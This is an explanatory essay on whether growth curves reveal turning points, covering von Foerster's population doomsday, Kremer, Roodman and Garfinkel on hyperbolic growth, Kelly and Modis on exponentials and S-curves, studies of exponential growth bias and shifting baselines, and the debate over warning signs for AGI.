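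A better defence of the paper is that its forecast was conditional. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two thousand years. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe this would literally happen and was using the equation to get attention. He and his co-authors answered their critics in 1962 with an article whose title contrasted "projections" with "forecasts". They also proposed keeping the population constant, which they wrote would require people to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

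The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then. Population is still growing, partly because death rates have also fallen, but the explosion did not happen. The paper correctly identified what would have to change, and predicted that changing it would be extraordinarily difficult. Most of the fall happened because couples chose to have fewer children, and only some governments used coercion.

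A projection of this kind can be useful even when the projected event never happens, because it shows that the trend must end, though not when or what will end it. In 1960 a reader could have confidently concluded that population growth would depart from the hyperbola before 2026, since an infinite population is impossible. But the reader could not have told from the curve whether the departure would come in 1963 or 2020, or through famine or smaller families.

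Refitting the curve afterwards does not remove the difficulty. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a version with doomsday near 2100 also fits reasonably well. A sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a limit to growth and finds another reasonable fit, this time with no doomsday. The population record is compatible with all these curves, which lead to very different futures.

### Later hyperbolas and Garfinkel's objections

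The idea that larger populations grow faster outlasted the forecast, and economists gave it a clearer mechanism. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the fact that any number of people can use the same invention. He assumed that output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is less than 1 because land is limited. He also assumed that population always expands until income per head is back at subsistence, so its growth rate is proportional to that of technology. If each person is equally likely to invent something, technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people. Population's growth rate is therefore proportional to population, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

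Kremer found that this described most of the record from one million BC onwards. He also tested the idea without fitting a curve. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more inventions, the regions that began with more people should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived, and they had. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This supports the mechanism, although the comparison covers only a handful of regions, which differed in much besides population.

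The mechanism also explains why the hyperbola ended. It depends on people turning higher income into more children, and in the twentieth century richer families had fewer. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, calls this the cancellation of a singularity. Technology kept improving, but it no longer produced a proportionate increase in the number of people who could improve it. He suggests that AI might restore the loop by letting people turn money into researchers directly. This is speculation about a new cause, which the old population data cannot support.

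David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a related equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, over some twelve thousand years. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible futures. In the median case, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy has no natural tendency to settle into steady growth, not as a literal forecast. A hyperbola requires ever faster growth, but world output has grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the two decades before. A forecaster who relies on this curve has to explain why the last fifty years do not fit it.

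In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel goes further and doubts that growth was ever hyperbolic. He argues that estimates of population and output before about 1500 are extremely unreliable, and that those for the distant past are often little better than guesses. Much of the apparent fit comes from the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution. Without it, the data do not clearly show growth rates rising in proportion to size. A few long periods of roughly steady growth, separated by jumps in the growth rate, could explain the record about as well, and the economist Robin Hanson has proposed such a history. Growth is clearly much faster now than it was ten thousand years ago, but Garfinkel asks whether it accelerated all along or in a few separate episodes.

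I think Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the early data, but Kremer's isolated regions are some evidence against him that he can't dismiss as unreliable data.

If growth accelerated smoothly, a well-informed person in 1690 could have extended the curve and expected faster growth over the next century, but if it rose in jumps, the earlier trend could not have shown the change in advance. A forecaster who extended the growth rate that Yakovenko gives for the years just before 1693 would have expected the world's population to rise by 5 or 6% between 1730 and 1790, but it rose by about a third.

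## The view that the turning point is an illusion of the observer's position

Kurzweil takes a long exponential trend as a sign that a great change is close. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that the change would seem equally close from any point on the curve. He made this argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his website The Technium that responded to Kurzweil's book of the previous year. Kelly called the singularity "a phantom that will materialize anytime you observe exponential acceleration retrospectively". If he is right, someone who feels that the steep part has just begun would have felt the same in any other year.

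### Why an exponential has no knee

Suppose a quantity grows exponentially, so that N(t) = N₀e^(rt). Its value s years later is

N(t + s) = N₀e^(r(t + s)) = e^(rs) × N(t).

Moving along the curve is therefore the same as multiplying it by a constant, which on an ordinary plot only changes the numbers on the vertical axis. If two people a century apart each plot the last hundred years, with the latest value at the top of the page, they draw the same picture.

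Suppose observers in 1800 and 2000 each plot the same exponential curve up to their own date and mark the "knee" where it reaches a tenth of its present height. The quantity was at a tenth of its present value about 3.3 doublings ago (log₂ 10). With a doubling time of ten years, the knee is always about 33 years in the past, so the first observer places it in 1767 and the second in 1967. At any date, half of the present total was also added within the last doubling time.

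The apparent knee of an exponential depends on the scale of the plot and how far the curve is extended. In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2006) plotted one exponential at four vertical scales, and the knee moved from time 70 on the first plot to time 7 on the last. Philip Winston, whose pictures Kelly added to his essay, extended the curve instead. He started with a curve that looks vertical thirty years ahead and continued it ten years at a time. With each extension, the stretch that had looked vertical now looked flat, and a new vertical stretch appeared at the edge.

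The proof works only when the growth rate is constant, so exponentials are the only smooth curves it covers. On von Foerster's hyperbola, population grew by 0.6% a year in 1860 and 1.5% in 1960, and no choice of axis can make those two rates equal. Kelly's argument therefore refutes claims of a turning point based on where an ordinary plot gets steep, but not claims based on comparing growth rates. Kelly also says that the view would have been the same at almost any time in history. This assumes that the growth rate never changed, which is the point in dispute and which Yakovenko's population curves contradict.

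### A chart that always ends today

Kelly's second mathematical point is about a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" in Kurzweil's book. It plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows the years since each event, and the vertical axis shows the years from that event to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Kurzweil's points stopped about thirty years before Kelly wrote. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, where the gap between events shrinks to nothing.

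The date of that climax comes from measuring time backwards from the present. A straight line on such a chart means that the gap equals aτᵇ, where τ is the number of years before the present and a and b are constants. If the line slopes down towards the present, b is positive, so the gap reaches zero at τ = 0, which is today by definition. The gap also cannot exceed τ, because the next event on the list has already happened. An event of ten years ago, for example, cannot have a gap longer than ten years. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin (who had died in 1790) drawing the chart in 1800 and finding that the singularity was due that year.

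A list of 28 milestones that Modis (2012) gives in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* can be used to try this out. These are the last eight, dated by Modis from the year 2000:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Years before 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 4,707 |
| Greek democracy | 2,437 | 997 | 2,237 |
| Decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 1,240 |
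| Printing press | 539 | 316 | 339 |
| Steam engine | 223 | 123 | 23 |
| Electricity, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | – |
| Transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | – |
| Internet | 5 | – | – |

An observer in 1800 would have known the first five milestones. The gaps between them fall from 2,470 years to 316, and the latest was then only 23 years old, so history would have seemed to be speeding up towards 1800, just as it seemed to be speeding up towards 2000 for an observer in 2000.

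Events exactly a century apart, however, would make a level row of points on these axes, so a downward slope is some evidence of acceleration, provided the list is a fair sample of what happened. Modis, who compiled many of the lists that Kurzweil plotted, doubts that it is. One list came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. People also remember recent events better. An acquaintance told Modis he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. Modis thinks fading memory could by itself explain the pattern. When he extended an exponential through the milestones, the next ones fell in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022.

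In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", for the same reasons Kelly had given. Kurzweil had meant the chart only to show that change had sped up. In his view, a forecaster may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and must also check that the technologies needed to sustain the growth will be available.

### Levels that matter

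Kurzweil also granted that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he argued that growth has greater effects at some points on the curve than at others, again using the internet as his example. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. Both increases were three doublings and look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the second had far greater consequences.

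This seems a good answer, because the proof relies on rescaling the vertical axis at will, and some quantities can be compared with a meaningful level set by something outside the curve. For a communications network, that level is the number of people who might join. For computers, Kurzweil uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his conservative estimate of what it takes to simulate a human brain. Once someone has fixed such a level, observers in every century get the same date for reaching it. The argument then depends on whether reaching that level will transform society.

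Kelly also argued, without relying on curves, that people inside a shift to a new level of organisation cannot perceive it. He illustrates this with a joke about cavemen round a fire, in which one notices that they are all talking, in words, and the others have no idea what he means. When Kelly republished the essay in 2026, a reader objected that he had proved something only about smooth exponentials. In a phase transition the rules change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, as when water on a steady flame warms and then boils. Kelly agreed that he had run the two ideas together, and wrote that a phase transition could come "any day now". He therefore does not take the essay's mathematics as a reason to rule out sudden change.

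### Price's living scientists

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave a well-known example of the illusion on the first page of *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), where he wrote that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at that moment. This sounds like a remarkable fact about the 1960s.

Suppose that the number of people who have ever become scientists doubles every D years, and that a career lasts L years. Everyone who joined more than L years ago has left, and at that time the total was 2^(−L/D) of what it is now. The share still at work is therefore

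1 − 2^(−L/D).

If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, the number doubles three times in a career, and the share of all scientists so far who are contemporaries is 1 − 1/8, or seven-eighths. This share does not depend on the date, so it is the same for every generation of scientists as long as the doubling time and the length of a career stay the same.

The doubling time stayed roughly the same for a long while. Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, put it at 10 to 15 years over nearly three centuries. A later count of doctorates, in the Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, found that the number had doubled about every 18 years since 1961, so Price's sentence was still true decades after he wrote it.

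A reader can still learn from the sentence that growth is fast compared with a human career. If the number of scientists doubled only every 150 years, 19% of all scientists to date would still be at work, instead of 87.5%. But the higher figure doesn't reveal when the growth began or whether it is about to change.

A human timescale, combined with a level that matters, can also pick out a real date on a pure exponential. Suppose a technology will cause serious harm when it reaches a certain level, and a country needs six years to pass a law and put it into force. If the technology doubles every two years, lawmakers must start by the time it reaches an eighth of the harmful level. If it doubles every twenty years, they can wait until it reaches 81%. In both cases there is a last year in which lawmakers can start and still be in time, even though the growth rate does not change in that year.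 The date depends on the harmful level as well as the six years, because the growth in any six-year period is the same as in any other, eightfold for the faster technology.

### Modis and the growth that is left

Modis agrees that an exponential has no knee, but he rejects the premise, shared by Kelly and Kurzweil, that growth is exponential. One of his headings reads "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves", and he treats logistic growth as a law of nature. A logistic curve has a midpoint and a ceiling, so an observer does have a position relative to them. Modis therefore asked how much growth is left when people begin to call a process explosive.

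Modis first compared the logistic with the exponential that it resembles early on. When the logistic has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds it by a fraction p/(1 − p). The gap is 11% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 13%, and 100% at the midpoint. He judges that nobody could still confuse the two curves once the gap reaches 15%. So if a process has only just begun to depart from its exponential, its ceiling is about seven times its present level.

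He then looked at three cases. American oil production had reached 7% of its eventual total in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. World population was at 8% of its expected ceiling when its explosion began, by some historians' dating. He put the number of transistors on a chip at 12.5% of its ceiling by assuming that only three more doublings were possible. He concluded that anyone at the "knee" should expect growth to at most seven to fourteen times the present level.

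But Modis's estimate depends on where he puts the knee, and his own drawings show that it has no definite place. In 2006 he had also considered dating the population explosion to about 1950, which puts the knee at 28% of the ceiling, and had allowed transistors five more doublings, which puts it at 3%. At that time he limited further growth to a factor of 30, or 100 to be safe. For transistors, he assumed the ceiling he was supposed to be estimating, and it was probably too low. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had about 7 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold increase where Modis had allowed at most eightfold. He was counting Intel's processors, so this isn't a strict test.

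### Why early data do not show the ceiling

Even if every exponential is the start of an S-curve, the early data say very little about how high the S-curve will go. Here are two logistic curves that both pass through 10 in year 0 and 69.5 in year 20:

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 26.7 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| 40 | 356 | 466 |
| 60 | 803 | 2,545 |
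| 80 | 968 | 7,046 |

During the first twenty years the curves are never much more than 1% apart, because the one with a ceiling ten times as high starts with a slightly slower growth rate. An observer in year 20 would need extremely good data to tell which one applies. By then the lower curve has reached 7% of its ceiling, the level at which Modis put the knee for oil.

Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. Their rule of thumb is that the ceiling is known to within 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. An observer therefore has to wait until about the midpoint, when yearly gains are largest, to get even this precision.

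In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) also warns that fitting programs tend to give ceilings that are too low, especially when the data are noisy. He corrects for this by making several fits and keeping the highest ceiling, but his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error.

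This should make people wary of anyone who confidently announces that a trend will soon level off. Modis fitted world population twice and got a ceiling of about 9 billion from twentieth-century data and 1.75 trillion from data going back to the time of Christ. In 2005 he forecast that internet use would level off at 72% of the population in the United States and not much above 67% in the European Union, although he allowed that a second wave of growth might follow. More than 90% of people in both places now use it.

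Price also forecast saturation. According to Today in Science History, he calculated that if science kept growing as it had, there would be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog, and put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. Like von Foerster's doomsday, this showed only that growth had to slow at some point. In 1965 he thought growth in the leading scientific countries had been falling behind since about 1950 and would virtually break down 30 to 45 years after that, while developing countries kept the world total doubling. The Future of Life Institute's count partly supports this, since American doctorates began to level off in 1971 and China's growth later helped keep the world total rising.

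Epidemics are a harder case, because a curve can bend without having a ceiling nearby. In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues modelled a lockdown in which people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another. Infections first grow exponentially, then the curve bends for some time and settles into a second exponential. The curve bends however strict the confinement is, but the second exponential is a decline only if confinement is strict enough. Otherwise infections keep growing, more slowly, until the virus runs short of people to infect. With typical values from their fit to Spanish data, cases double every 1.7 days before the lockdown and about every 31 days long after it, so the epidemic is still growing despite the sharp bend.

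The researchers fitted the model to Spain's figures for 1 to 29 March 2020. It matched those figures well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. They estimated a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak at all. Better records would not have solved the problem, because the forecasts also spread widely with error-free artificial data. On 30 March Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The peak doesn't refute the 26% estimate, which applied to the measures in force before the closure.

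## The view that the signs come in time but people misread them or wait for one another

In March 2020, known coronavirus infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000. The count was public, and for much of the month it doubled about every three days. Towards the end of the month one American in four still opposed social distancing, according to a poll that Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) cite in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. Even a perfect reader of data needs time to confirm that a trend has changed speed, but that delay cannot explain opposition so late in the month.

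If such cases are typical, the evidence of a great change arrives early enough, but people fail to use it. They may underestimate how fast something is growing, get used to the change while it happens, or notice it and wait for somebody else to react.

### Misjudged growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, often by projecting it almost linearly. The best-known demonstration is a 1975 experiment by the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. They gave people five yearly values of a pollution index that rose from 3 to 148, multiplying by about 2.7 each year, and asked what it would be five years later. At the same rate it would reach about 22,000, but nine out of ten people gave less than half of that.

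Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise such errors in a formula. If a quantity multiplies by e^b in each period, people continue it as though it multiplied by αe^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. For the pollution index, where b is 1, an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 mean that people project growth of 22% a year instead of the true 172%, and arrive at about 400 after five years. Showing them more of the curve did not help, but inverting the series did, for example by replacing population density, which rises, with land per person, which falls. According to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made much smaller errors with falling series, although only about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave the correct answer.

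Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and complains that researchers have cited it for decades without checking it. The task also has a weakness, because someone who doubts that pollution can grow 150-fold in five years will give a low answer even if he can multiply. That doubt is reasonable, since most real exponential growth eventually slows.

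Later experimenters avoided this problem by stating the growth rate. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated how a disease that started with 974 cases would spread over 30 days. The experimenters told some of them the daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rate | Median answer, given doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
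| Cases at 9% a day (doubling in 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases at 26% a day (doubling in 3 days) | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing from the faster rate to the slower | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

For the fast disease, the median answer was 17 times higher among people who knew the doubling time. They could count ten doublings, while the others had to compound 26% thirty times in their heads. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from errors in mental arithmetic, which a calculator would prevent. The last row is the most worrying for policy, because people who heard growth rates gave estimates of the benefit of slowing the disease that were more than 100 times too low.

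Lammers and colleagues tested whether correcting the error changes what people want done, in three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too many for the first three days and too few for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 46% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, and their guesses for the early days were higher, so they were not simply assuming that the disease was rare. The result is a little ambiguous, because people who had not followed the news might also guess a series that was too flat.

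In another study, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. Their guesses curved upward more than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more strongly.

The last study is the cleanest because everyone knew the current number of cases and the doubling time. Half of the participants estimated the total 15 days ahead directly, and the others estimated it in three-day steps. The stepwise estimates were 173% higher, and the participants who made them were more willing to support distancing and a lockdown. In both experiments, chance alone would produce a difference in support this large about one time in forty or fifty. This is respectable evidence for a short-term effect on opinions, but nobody measured whether the participants then stayed at home.

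A correct calculation could still have given a bad forecast. Doubling every three days for 15 days multiplies a number by 32, so anyone who applied that rate to the 200,000 cases at the end of March would have expected 6.4 million by mid-April. By then the country had confirmed a little over 600,000, because growth had slowed as people kept apart. Someone who intuitively drew the curve too flat might have come closer by luck.

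Most of this evidence concerns lay people working without tools. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, notes that people with advanced training in mathematics also show the bias, but epidemiologists do not forecast by intuition. In a better test of experts, in April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for four predictions about the pandemic's effects by the end of the year. The experts did better than even the most numerate quarter of the public, but they still substantially underestimated the pandemic. For each question, the experts also gave a range that should have had a 75% chance of containing the true answer, but on average their ranges contained it for only 1.8 of the four questions. Epidemiologists and statisticians can compound a growth rate, so their mistakes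 probably lay in what they assumed about the disease and the response to it.

### Reading a logarithmic graph

A logarithmic plot should help people judge exponential growth, because it turns the curve into a straight line, which people extend well. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested this with 521 people and found that both logarithmic scales and mathematical knowledge reduced the bias. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports a similar benefit for growth rates of around 31%, typical of the early epidemic. The range of the vertical axis did not affect people's predictions from logarithmic graphs.

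Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, got a much less encouraging result. They showed about 2,000 Americans the national death count up to 18 April 2020, half of them on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic one. The participants then said whether deaths had risen more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. They answered a similar question about an invented infection and predicted the death count a week ahead. A prediction counted as accurate if it fell within the 95% range of a standard forecasting model. The regression coefficients imply these shares:

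| Task | Linear graph | Logarithmic graph |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about the real deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Correct about the invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| Accurate prediction | 41% | 30% |

Guessing between two periods would give about 50%, so a score of 10% means nearly everyone misread the logarithmic graph in the same way, taking a shorter climb on the page to mean fewer deaths. However, the logarithmic group predicted too many deaths on average, and more than the linear group did.

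The question favoured the linear graph because it asked about amounts. Deaths rose by about 7,000 in the earlier period and about 11,000 in the later one, but they multiplied by about 2.7 in the first and only doubled in the second. A participant who chose the earlier period therefore gave the wrong answer, even though deaths were growing at a faster rate then. Anyone looking for a turning point needs the growth rate, and Romano and colleagues did not test whether readers of the linear graph had noticed that the rate was falling.

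They also report that people who saw the linear graph were more worried about the health crisis and wanted shops to stay closed for about two weeks longer, though their support for closing them was weaker. These findings are fragile. In a simple comparison, the two groups differed by only about two days in how long they wanted shops closed, which could easily have been chance. The larger effects appear after the researchers adjust for other variables, including participants' answers to the graph questions, which the type of graph had strongly influenced. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* (Sevi, Aviña and colleagues, 2020) found no effect on opinions among Canadians.

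Expertise only partly prevents misreading, since Romano and colleagues cite earlier work in which even experts had trouble with logarithmic graphs. But people who work with growth data can calculate the rate for each period instead of judging it by eye, and then the choice of scale hardly matters.

### Moving baselines

A person can read every number correctly and still compare it with the wrong starting point. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome" in his field. Using anecdotes as evidence, he argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so a huge decline over several generations looked modest to each of them.

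In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how fast people's sense of normal weather changes. They counted the posts about weather among 2.18 billion Twitter messages sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week of the year, they compared temperatures with the average for 1981 to 1990. People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but the effect faded with repetition. In cold weeks, temperatures 3 °C below the old average no longer attracted extra comment once a county had had them for more than five years in a row. Unusual heat seemed to become unremarkable even faster, though this estimate was less precise.

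The pattern suggests that people base their idea of normal weather on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier, and most heavily on that of two to four years earlier. They still minded extreme weather, as the mood of their other messages was worse in extreme weeks even after five to ten years of such temperatures.

Moore and colleagues then applied this moving baseline to climate projections for a future with very high emissions. The United States becomes much hotter during this century relative to 1981–2010, but a typical year is only slightly warmer than normal relative to the moving baseline, and about one year in four is cooler.

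People who judge change against a moving baseline miss some kinds of change more easily than others. Suppose they always compare a quantity with its value five years ago. If it grows at 1% a year, it always looks about 5% above normal, and they never register the total growth. If growth rises to 3%, the gap widens from 5% to 16% over the next five years and then stays there, so the change in growth rate is noticeable until people get used to the larger gap. If the quantity doubles every year, it is always 32 times its level five years before, which would be hard to overlook even with a very short memory.

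The number of messages is also an indirect measure, because people may stop remarking on hot summers while still believing that summers have become hotter. Climate scientists who compare each year with a fixed period do not depend on memory, but voters may not share their sense of how much has changed.

Single striking events can partly correct people's misreading of a trend. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* uses a survey of about 1,600 people who compared the heat of 2022 with that of earlier years. Each record-breaking day raised their rating of excessive heat by 0.008 points on a five-point scale. The records had no detectable effect on belief in climate change.

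Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, found that people rated the impact of climate change higher when a gradual trend was presented as a yes-or-no record instead of as temperatures. They told 799 people about an invented town with cold winters. Half saw a graph of its average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph of whether its lake had frozen each winter. The two graphs showed equally strong trends. On a ten-point scale, people who saw the temperatures rated the impact at 6.6, and people who saw the lake record rated it at 7.5, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect also appeared in a repeat with 440 people, in an experiment with real lakes and temperatures, and when the temperature graph included a trend line.

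Another experiment, with 398 people, suggests a reason. Of those who saw the lake record, 73% thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither record contained one, because the researchers had generated the data with a constant rate of change. When a record shows only whether the lake froze each winter, steady warming looks like a run of frozen winters followed by a run of open water, and people see a break between them.

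Training may not prevent this mistake. Liu and colleagues wrote a statistical model that calculated the probability of a sudden shift in each year, and it too concentrated the probability on fewer years when it had only the yes-or-no data. A model that allows only for an abrupt change will fit one even to a gradual trend, so an analyst studying milestones should also test whether a gradual trend fits. The lake graph raised people's concern about a real trend, but it also led many of them to see a turning point that did not exist.

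### Waiting for others

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. When two other people in the room, secretly working for the experimenters, ignored it, only one student in ten reported it. In groups of three ordinary participants, someone reported the smoke 38% of the time. If the members had acted as they would have alone, the figure would have been 1 − 0.25³, or 98%.

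All the students could see the smoke. Those who stayed in the room later explained it as steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and the calm of the others made such explanations easier to believe. Each person was hiding some worry and assumed the others were as calm as they looked.

People do not always behave like this. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and in about nine out of ten at least one bystander stepped in. But a fight is hard to mistake for anything else. The first years of an economic transformation, like the smoke, have several harmless explanations.

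In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), who writes about the dangers of AI, built an argument on the experiment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes his point that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argued that no event will do the same for AGI, and that people waiting for one will wait until it is too late.

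*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists abilities that many people had proposed as signs that AGI was close, such as playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. Machines acquired these abilities, but most people did not conclude that AGI was close. The page suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had agreed on it beforehand. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, and people kept arguing about how close AGI was. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction but does not prove that people were afraid to react. They may have sincerely concluded that a machine can be very good at chess or mathematics without being close to general intelligence.

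Yudkowsky also cited experts who misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi, by Yudkowsky's account, was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. These cases are better evidence that signs can be unclear even to the best-informed people, since neither man was misreading a graph or waiting for permission to speak. They are closer to supporting the view that only hindsight can tell.

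Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, replied in 2021 with *Beyond Fire Alarms*. She argued that fire alarms are a poor model for how societies respond to risk, and that people often act on accumulating evidence without one. The students in the smoke had six minutes and sat among strangers, whereas people who worry about a long trend have years to publish, argue and find out what others privately think. In May 2023, for instance, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No single event had forced them to sign, and afterwards the worry was much harder to dismiss as eccentric, though signing required little of them.

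The history of the ozone layer partly supports each side. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans could destroy ozone, and the United States banned most such sprays in 1978, before anyone had seen serious damage. The worldwide treaty came only in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. Accumulating evidence was enough for some countries to take a cheap first step, while nearly all countries came to an agreement after a widely known discovery.

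Evidence from the spring of 2020 also gives Grace's position some support. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone records to compare American businesses on either side of boundaries where the rules differed. Customer visits fell by about 60 percentage points. Legal orders explained only 7 of those points, and the fall began before the orders, so most people were evidently not waiting for the government. But that spring also had something like an alarm. On 11 March the World Health Organization declared a pandemic and the National Basketball Association suspended its season, and within days cancelling plans had become normal. The phone records cannot show how many people stayed at home because of the case numbers and how many because everyone else did.

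## What can a straight line on a logarithmic plot hide?

A straight line on a logarithmic plot means that a quantity has grown by a constant percentage in each period, but it doesn't show why, or whether the growth will continue. One small part of the quantity may be growing much faster than the rest, or the total may be close to a ceiling. The line may have stayed straight only because new inventions kept arriving, or because people kept spending more on research. The same progress measured in another unit may not make a straight line.

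### A fast sector in a slow economy

Suppose that an economy's output Y is the sum of several sectors, and that sector i produces Yᵢ and grows at rate gᵢ. In a year that sector adds gᵢYᵢ to output. Adding up all the sectors and dividing by Y gives the growth rate of the total:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …,

where sᵢ = Yᵢ/Y is sector i's share of output. The total's growth rate is thus an average of the sectors' rates, in which each sector counts in proportion to its share.

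Suppose a new sector produces 0.1% of output and grows 30% a year, while everything else grows 2%. Total growth starts at 0.001 × 30% + 0.999 × 2%, or 2.03%. Each year the ratio of the new sector to the rest rises by a factor of 1.30/1.02, about 1.27.

| Year | New sector's share | Growth of total output | Output compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.03% | equal |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 1% higher |
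| 15 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 4% higher |
| 20 | 11% | 5.2% | 13% higher |
| 25 | 30% | 10.4% | 43% higher |
| 30 | 59% | 18.6% | 145% higher |

For the first ten years, total output looks like a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Growth reaches 16% a little after year 28, when the new sector makes up half the economy. A historian would probably date the turning point to somewhere between years 15 and 25, but both parts of the economy grow at constant rates throughout. Total growth accelerates because the faster-growing part becomes a larger share of the economy, which is a composition effect.

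With two sectors and continuously compounded rates, the total's growth rate rises each year by

s(1 − s)(g₁ − g₂)²,

where s is the new sector's share. In the example this is less than a hundredth of a percentage point a year at the start and about one and a half points a year when s is one half. The expression is never negative, so a sum of steadily growing parts can only speed up.

The example assumes that the new sector keeps growing at 30%, which is rare. Many things grow faster than the economy while they are small, but as the economist Robin Hanson (2000) writes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, they almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them. An observer who treats every fast-growing sector as the start of a transformation will therefore raise many false alarms. Even sustained growth in the quantity of a product does not raise its share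 of spending if its price falls just as fast.

### Hanson's four exponentials

Hanson applied the same idea to all of human history. He took 54 estimates of world output over two million years and fitted a sum of four exponentials, which he calls growth modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of output from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
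| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

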